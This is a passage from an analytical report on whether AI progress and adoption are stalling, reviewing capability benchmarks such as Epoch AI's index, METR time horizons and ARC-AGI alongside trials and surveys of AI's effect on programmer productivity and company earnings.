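The three-year period for the late 2024 reports ends in late 2027, and the one for the reaction to GPT-5 ends in August 2028. The market fall of autumn 2026 came within both periods, so it would support these forecasts if a stall or a lasting cut in spending follows in time. Eden's three years had ended by then, but he could fairly claim credit if a winter began in 2027.

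### What the scores leave open

The optimists missed more deadlines partly because they set more of them. Among the forecasts of a winter or a stall since 2018, only Ruthenis's gave a date, so none of the others could miss a deadline. Amodei's "could come as early as 2026" doesn't set a deadline either, and deserves no more credit than Piekniewski's comparison with a stock market crash.

Narrow claims proved more accurate than broad ones in both camps. The reporters of 2024 understood one training method, Marcus understood one persistent weakness, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters predicted benchmark results well a few months ahead. People went wrong mostly when they generalized from a fact about one technique to the whole field. Pessimists who did this tended to assume developers would find no way around the obstacle, while optimists such as Musk assumed no further obstacles remained.

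The failure of past winter forecasts is weak evidence that the next one will fail. Suppose the deep learning boom began in 2012 and ends in 2027, and someone warned every year that it would end within three years. The twelve warnings from 2012 to 2023 would be wrong, and those from 2024 to 2026 would be right. The first twelve would also be wrong if the boom lasted until 2040, so a run of false alarms cannot show which case we are in.

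The arguments behind a failed forecast are more informative. Anyone who now argues, as Eden did, that AI costs too much to run has to explain why the price of a given ability has fallen so fast since 2023. Anyone who argues that neural networks cannot learn a particular skill has to explain how it differs from the skills earlier critics named. But the older failures do little to test the argument that spending has outrun revenue, because in 2018 no company was spending enough on AI for the question to arise.

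## Measurements of AI capability

A stall is the easiest of the four links to check, because researchers have tested AI systems throughout the boom on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. By the test set out earlier, a stall would appear as a marked slowdown over two years on several independent measures. But most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. Scores can stay flat early on, when nearly every model fails, and again later, when nearly every model passes, however fast AI is improving.

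### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which lets it compare models that never took the same tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. An algorithm searches for the values that best fit all the recorded scores. Results from models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare all the models on one scale, much as a chess federation can use shared opponents to rank two players who have never met. Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

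The formula also shows why a single benchmark stops being useful so quickly. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 150 and α = 0.2, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024 and at about 142 on the index, would score 17%. GPT-5 would score 50%, and GPT-6 Astra, at 167, would score 97%. The benchmark would have gone from very hard to almost useless in 21 months.

The index rose by 17 points in the 13 months between the releases of GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and its earlier analysis put it at about 15. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

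The index's growth rate varies widely from one pair of models to another. It gained less than 8 points in the eight months from o1 to GPT-5, a rate of about 12 a year, then rose faster. One slightly slow year would therefore be weak evidence of a stall.

At half the recent rate, the index would gain 8 points a year. If it had grown that slowly after GPT-5, the best model of September 2026 would have scored about 159. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam offers the rule of thumb that a gain of about five points corresponds to a doubling in the length of software task a model completes 80% of the time. By that rule, the actual gain of 17 points corresponds to a roughly tenfold increase in task length, and half that gain to a roughly threefold increase.

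Users would still have noticed a threefold increase. Epoch AI also estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so half of today's rate is close to the pace of 2023. Two years at that pace would arguably count as a stall and would hurt companies that had borrowed expecting faster progress, although models would keep improving.

So far there is more evidence of acceleration than of slowing. In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributed to reasoning models. In November METR, the group that measures how long a task AI can complete, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported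 in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

That result should be read with some caution. Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's overall estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 and covers only the kinds of task that are easy to measure. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence about what caused the speed-up. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. The case for acceleration at Anthropic therefore relies heavily on models that outsiders can't test. But GPT-6 Astra, which is public, sits slightly above Epoch AI's trend, so the case against a slowdown doesn't rely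 heavily on those models.

### METR's time horizon

METR expresses AI capability in hours of human work because an index score has no everyday meaning. It pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt a set of computer tasks, and usually defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

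GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023. METR put GPT-5's at 214 minutes and, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours. It tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The 2025 paper attributed the gains mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, as one would expect if error correction can overcome the compounding of errors over long tasks.

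A 50% success rate is a generous standard. Naam gives the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview as four hours. Suppose its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours. The odds of success are then 1 to 1 on a 16-hour task and 4 to 1 on a four-hour task, so they halve each time the task doubles in length. For a task of t hours, this gives

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/16)

The model would complete about 89% of two-hour tasks and a third of 32-hour tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is extrapolated well beyond what METR can verify, since measuring a 99% horizon reliably would require many more very short tasks. But it helps explain why a model that often completes two-day programming tasks may be unfit for work in which one failure in a hundred is too many.

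A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice of threshold affects estimates of what a model can do today much more than estimates of how fast models are improving.

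### The limits of METR's tasks

To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the confidence interval for its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate was twice that of the leading model two months earlier, and that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. From then on, METR could use the old tasks to show that a model was at least as good as its predecessors, but not how much better it was.

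The figures for earlier models were also less reliable than the smooth chart suggests. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered most, largely in cybersecurity and machine learning. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could noticeably change a model's horizon. AI companies deliberately train their models on those subjects, so the extra successes might not show much about other work. When METR later changed its tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

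The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons after allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, for example, every horizon would be half as long as reported, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. If METR's best programmers mostly took the hardest tasks, the long tasks would look too short and recent progress would look too slow.

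Equal steps on METR's scale aren't equally hard. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. The leading models crossed most of this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1, which had a horizon of about 40 minutes, at the end of 2024. METR's chart probably exaggerates progress in those two years, but this objection doesn't apply to the later growth from one hour to twelve.

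Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* raises a more basic objection. METR's tasks can be scored automatically and involve no other people or agents, and few of them penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also considers the human comparison group small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion may be too strong, and whether AI will replace workers is a separate question from whether progress has stalled. A narrow benchmark can still detect a slowdown on the tasks it covers, but it can't show that progress on those tasks carries over to the rest of an office job.

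On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

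Models did much worse on the judgement tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Critics of current methods would predict this pattern, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. With only one round of results, though, nobody can tell whether models are improving slowly at judgement or not at all.

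### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

The ARC-AGI tests, which began with the ARC puzzles described earlier, matter here because François Chollet, a critic of scaling, designed them. If larger models trained by current methods could only repeat familiar skills, they should do badly on these tests for a long time.

The first ARC-AGI set, from 2019, remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was scoring 98% on it for $0.52 a puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of coloured grids but made the rules harder to find. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of these games. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a separate test made up of research-level mathematics problems.

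| Test | Best score at launch | Later score | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5%, March 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | Reasoning models use much more compute on each puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 99.9% with different software around the same model |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | A corrected set of 43 problems replaced the original 50 |

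The two later ARC-AGI-3 scores both belong to GPT-6 Astra and date from the same day. They differ in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, manages its memory and carries out its moves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, treats 62.7% as the fair comparison because it comes from the standard harness that other models use. The 99.9% score, which OpenAI advertises in *GPT-6 Astra*, comes from a harness with memory features that OpenAI designed. The extra 37 points come from better software around the model, which could benefit customers too, but they aren't progress over time.

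On the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% in September. This rise is hard to reconcile with a stall during 2026. It is weaker evidence against Chollet's theory of intelligence, because developers could have trained on similar games once they knew the format. The models would then have gained a new skill through extensive training. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

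In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems across all tiers, so the scores from 2025 and 2026 don't come from the same test. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise in scores. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored 58%, and the best model of July 2025 scored about 5%.

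GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the corrected problems and later solved the last, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The tier can no longer show whether another model is more capable than Astra.

### Faulty tests and expensive runs

Errors in a benchmark can also make progress appear to stall. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of programming, consists of 500 reported bugs in real software, and automatic checks determine whether a model has fixed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct fixes.

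That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that repaired every fault correctly could therefore score as little as 84%, and progress would seem to stop near there. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores because a model that remembers the expected repair can pass even a faulty check. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. The earlier rise in scores and their recent flatness are not good evidence about the pace of progress.

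Models still have room to improve on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well they use an ordinary computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. When it came out, models completed few of its long tasks in full. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch results are a poor baseline for a growth rate, because a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks is easier to earn than one that doesn't. OpenAI's two results are comparable with each other, and they suggest that the newer model is moderately better and much faster, though the times come from OpenAI's own simulation.

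Better scores can also come from spending more on each answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the improvement on advanced benchmarks depended on models that cost more to run, even while existing abilities were getting cheaper. If test scores are reported without prices, readers can therefore miss a slowdown in what customers get for their money.

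Both effects appeared in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own index of benchmarks, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort but was about 60% more expensive. About ten weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own measurements, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The two comparisons use different tests, and the second is OpenAI's own, but they fit the longer pattern in which the newest abilities are expensive for a few months and then become cheaper.

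### Results on real research work

The strongest evidence for a slowdown came from records of AI agents' work inside the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported monthly success rates on tasks that its researchers had given to agents, grouped by how long each task would have taken a person. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam interpreted the data from January to July as flat, meaning that agents could complete hardly any longer research tasks in practice, while METR's horizon was climbing steeply. OpenAI interpreted the same data as showing that success rates had generally risen, though people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

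Newer figures favour OpenAI's reading. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, estimates how often agents succeeded without help:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on four- to eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length they could handle at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so the new figures can't simply extend the old series. The mix of tasks may also have changed. The figures understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder work as they came to trust them, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

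Naam accepted in November that the length of tasks AI can complete had grown, but argued that at 80% reliability it was growing much more slowly than METR's trend implies. He estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes, after adjusting upwards for vague requests and broken tools. A chart that Google published with Gemini 4 Argon, its newest leading model, implies about nine minutes. Converting index scores into METR horizons gives lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

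A rough calculation helps to explain the gap. If the tasks in each group are assumed to have the middle length of the group's range, a curve like METR's drawn through OpenAI's two October figures gives a 50% success rate at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 50% horizon is then about eight times the 80% horizon, compared with about four times for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. On real work, agents fail fairly often even at short tasks and sometimes succeed at long ones. Other things, such as an unclear request or unfamiliar software, seem to matter more there than task length.

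OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

METR had warned that its tasks are tidier than real work and that its human testers lack the background knowledge employees have. Naam is right that converting METR's horizons directly into working hours exaggerates what agents can do. His evidence for slower growth is weaker, because small errors at the short end of the task range can change an 80% horizon substantially, and the detailed records cover only a few months at one company.

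Three other trials set a higher standard than finishing the task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second attempt at one paper, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index.

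METR's trial tested whether six models from two generations could speed up the training of a small language model, a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that human contributors need about $2,500 worth of work for each further 1% of speed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, produced no gain beyond random noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The ideas were often unoriginal, and above a budget of about $3,300 even the best model was less cost-effective than a person, but performance had still improved in less than a year.

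### Separating progress from worn-out tests

Several of the most striking results provide little evidence about whether progress is continuing now. Scores on the first ARC set and FrontierMath Tier 4 are almost as high as they can go, METR's earlier tasks were too easy to measure the limits of the best models, and SWE-bench Verified has an artificial ceiling. If results on all four stay flat through 2027, that should not be counted as a stall. The past gains are still real, but these tests can't detect a slowdown that begins after models have reached the highest level the tests can measure.

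The evidence that rules out a stall up to September 2026 comes from tests on which the latest scores are still below the maximum, or from comparisons across many tests. Epoch AI's index rose by about 25 points in the 21 months from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, compared with 16 or 17 in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which was new in March, rose steeply on an unchanged harness. OpenAI's records of real work are less independent, but they cover messy tasks not designed as a benchmark, and also show a clear improvement by October. Companies held back some finished models for safety reasons in 2026, so public scores may understate progress.

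The failures at judgement and original research are compatible with all of this. They support the claim that current methods are insufficient, and they would become evidence of a partial stall if METR's staff still found no AI-designed evaluation useful after another two generations of models. The newest measurements of the field as a whole go up to only November 2026. If progress began to slow that autumn, it would take two more years of scores to distinguish a stall from a few disappointing releases.

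## Trials and field studies of AI at work

Evidence on the disillusionment link has to come from the people and companies that use AI. Most of the good evidence is about programmers, who adopted AI tools early and whose work leaves a dated record of every change.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR, the group behind the time-horizon measurements, ran the best-known experiment in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. On average, the developers had spent five years on their project, and it had over a million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each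 task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

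Screen recordings help explain the result. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of how each project worked.

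The METR trial doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general. With only 16 people, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, and Becker and colleagues thought AI might well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Earlier trials had found gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company experiments with 4,867 developers and found that an AI autocomplete tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 points. But developers can raise that number by splitting their work into smaller tasks. The METR trial avoided this because developers defined each task before the coin toss that decided whether they could use AI.

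METR (2025) later wrote that people's poor estimates of their own speed-up were a much more robust finding than the slowdown itself. These errors also matter more for the bitter winter hypothesis. If users can believe they are a fifth faster when they are a fifth slower, surveys of satisfied workers are weak evidence that AI pays for itself. A company that bought AI because of such reports could be disappointed when it checked its accounts.

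### The follow-up of 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero effect, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

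METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

This kind of selection can hide a large effect. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours either way. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. Time also became harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an AI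 agent was running.

The 19% slowdown found in METR's first trial no longer describes current AI tools, but no trial has yet produced a reliable newer figure. Self-reported gains are much higher. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents estimated that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025, at about the time the first trial was measuring a slowdown. They were mostly describing other kinds of work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

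### The claim that 95% of companies got nothing

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, reported in its summary that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. This figure did the most to spread the idea that customers were disappointed. Fortune (2025) reported that stock market investors treated it as an indictment of AI as a whole, although the researchers had not quite claimed that. Senator still cited the figure in 2026.

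The sample was small and far from random. Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Estrada (2025) added to the confusion in early coverage by describing the study as based on 150 interviews.

The 95% itself comes from a chart that separates two kinds of product:

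| Kind of AI | Organisations that investigated it | Ran a pilot | Successfully implemented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose LLMs, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Only the second row gives a figure of 95%, and that figure includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded (5 ÷ 20), compared with four-fifths for general-purpose models (40 ÷ 50). Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) makes a similar objection and adds that the chart gives no sample sizes. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, 5% is two or three of them. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 16%.

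The paper also defines success in more than one way. Its chart counts a task-specific tool as a success only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. An appendix defines success as use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets. A tool that saved every clerk ten minutes a day might meet the second definition but not the first. The summary's "zero return" also includes companies that couldn't measure their return. A purchasing executive at a drug company asked the researchers how to put a number on helping scientists get their tools faster.

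The researchers measured returns six months after the pilot, which they acknowledge may be too soon. They report that large companies needed nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use, so a slow project could easily look like a failed one. They also had an interest in the outcome, since NANDA develops technical standards for networks of AI agents, and they recommend agents that remember and learn as the remedy.

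The interviews are more informative than the headline. Users complained that the tools didn't learn from feedback and needed the same background information every time. For quick jobs such as emails, 70% preferred AI to a junior colleague, but for long and complex projects 90% preferred the human. These complaints match the argument that LLMs need continual learning. Yet staff at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. The study is decent evidence that many custom-built tools disappointed their buyers in early 2025, but it can't support the claim that 95% of companies, or 95% of pilots, got nothing from AI.

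### Twice the code at one company

By 2026 researchers could follow programmers beyond the pilot stage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version.

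The company reached its target in the tenth month. In records for 802 developers, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The gain started at around 12% and grew as developers used the tools more. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

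The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have hit the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured how much the additional code was worth.

Much of the burden fell on reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence against faults that take months to surface.

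Adopting AI also raised output much more in newer code, by 44% in projects started since 2022 compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's discouraging result on mature projects. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The researchers consider the company unusually favourable to AI because it set no limits on use, so they treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

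### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, tracked work closer to the point where it reaches customers. It used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI.

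The gains shrank at every stage from writing code to releasing software. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects, and produced 30% more releases (packaged versions ready for users).

Demirer and colleagues studied four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any. A growing share of the new apps had almost no users. The apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use, which could save money without appearing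 in an app store.

### Why a large gain on one task shrinks

Suppose a software release takes 100 hours of work, of which 30 are coding. If AI makes coding three times as fast, those 30 hours become 10 and the release takes 80 hours. Total time falls by 20%. In general, if a task takes up a share s of the work and becomes k times as fast, the new total is

1 − s + s/k

of the old one. Even if coding took no time at all, the release would still take 70 hours. And other stages can get slower. If reviewing took 20 of the original hours and the extra code pushes that to 30, the total climbs back to 90 hours, and half the saving has gone.

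The formula assumes that developers need the same amount of human work for each release. In practice, extra code can sometimes make up for less reviewing or testing. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when neither can replace the other at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 for AI's output and the human work that follows, which is low. For a single stage in which the two inputs have equal weight, a standard production function then gives

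output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code, H is the amount of human work, and both start at 1. (The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25.) Tripling the code raises output by 24%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by 26%.

The equal weights are invented, but the pattern is general. Once code is plentiful, better coding adds almost nothing until AI also takes over some of the human work. Scores on programming benchmarks could therefore climb for years while customers' returns barely changed. Optimists also have a reason to be patient, because returns could rise quickly if AI became good enough at reviewing and testing, which are now the bottleneck.

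The gain is smaller still for the company as a whole. If software accounts for a tenth of a company's costs, a 20% saving on software cuts total costs by 2%, before the cost of AI. Even that saving appears in the accounts only if the company spends less on staff or sells something made in the freed hours.

### Company earnings

Surveys of managers show a similar gap between personal and company-wide gains. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Eighty per cent of those who used AI at work said it had improved their own productivity. Only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. That share was 39% a year earlier (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), a difference small enough to be chance.

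Over the same year, the share of AI-using organisations that had moved past pilots to wide use grew from 38% to 44%, but financial gains had not yet become more common. The share reporting large gains was also the same as in 2025, with about 6% of respondents crediting AI with at least 5% of earnings and calling its effect significant.

These answers are unaudited opinions. METR's trial is a reason to doubt the 80%, and few managers can know what their company would have earned without AI. Gains could also have grown while the 37% stayed flat, because a company whose gain rose from 1% of earnings to 3% counts once in both years. McKinsey sells advice on getting more out of AI, so it benefits from finding that AI has great promise but companies are using it poorly.

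Respondents had not lost faith in AI, though. Sixty per cent expected their organisation to invest more in it over the next year, although about 20% said that running costs had limited their use of it. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% of the 2026 respondents said it had. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the coming year rose to 39%.

Nearly three-quarters of the companies with the largest gains from AI had fundamentally redesigned some of their processes, compared with a quarter of the rest. One would expect this if human bottlenecks were holding back returns, though well-managed companies may simply be better at both redesigning processes and benefiting from AI.

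### The trough of disillusionment

People who expect a recovery after a disappointing period often appeal to Gartner's hype cycle, a five-stage curve of expectations over time. An early breakthrough attracts attention, and publicity raises expectations to a peak. Early projects then fail to deliver, and expectations fall into the "trough of disillusionment". Those who keep working with the technology learn what it is good for, and it finally reaches a plateau where many companies use it productively. In 2025 Gartner placed generative AI in the trough.

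It is reasonable to expect such a pattern because news of a technology spreads faster than the knowledge of how to use it. Research on the computers that companies bought between the 1970s and the 1990s found that they raised productivity only where companies also reorganised their work and trained their staff. The internet is the usual example of the pattern. Technology shares collapsed in 2000, but the number of people online kept growing.

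However, the hype cycle does not hold up well as a general law. In 2016 the venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then followed the curve even roughly. More than 50 appeared in only one year's chart. In 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. The curve is also hard to prove wrong, because Gartner's analysts use their judgement to place each technology on it and no stage has a fixed length.

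Within AI, neural networks came back after decades of neglect, while expert systems never recovered as an industry. If The Economist's estimate applied to generative AI, its chance of recovering from a trough would be about 40%. But the estimate averages very different technologies, few of which had hundreds of millions of users when expectations fell. Gartner's label is therefore poor evidence for either a winter or a later recovery.

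### Disappointing returns and growing use

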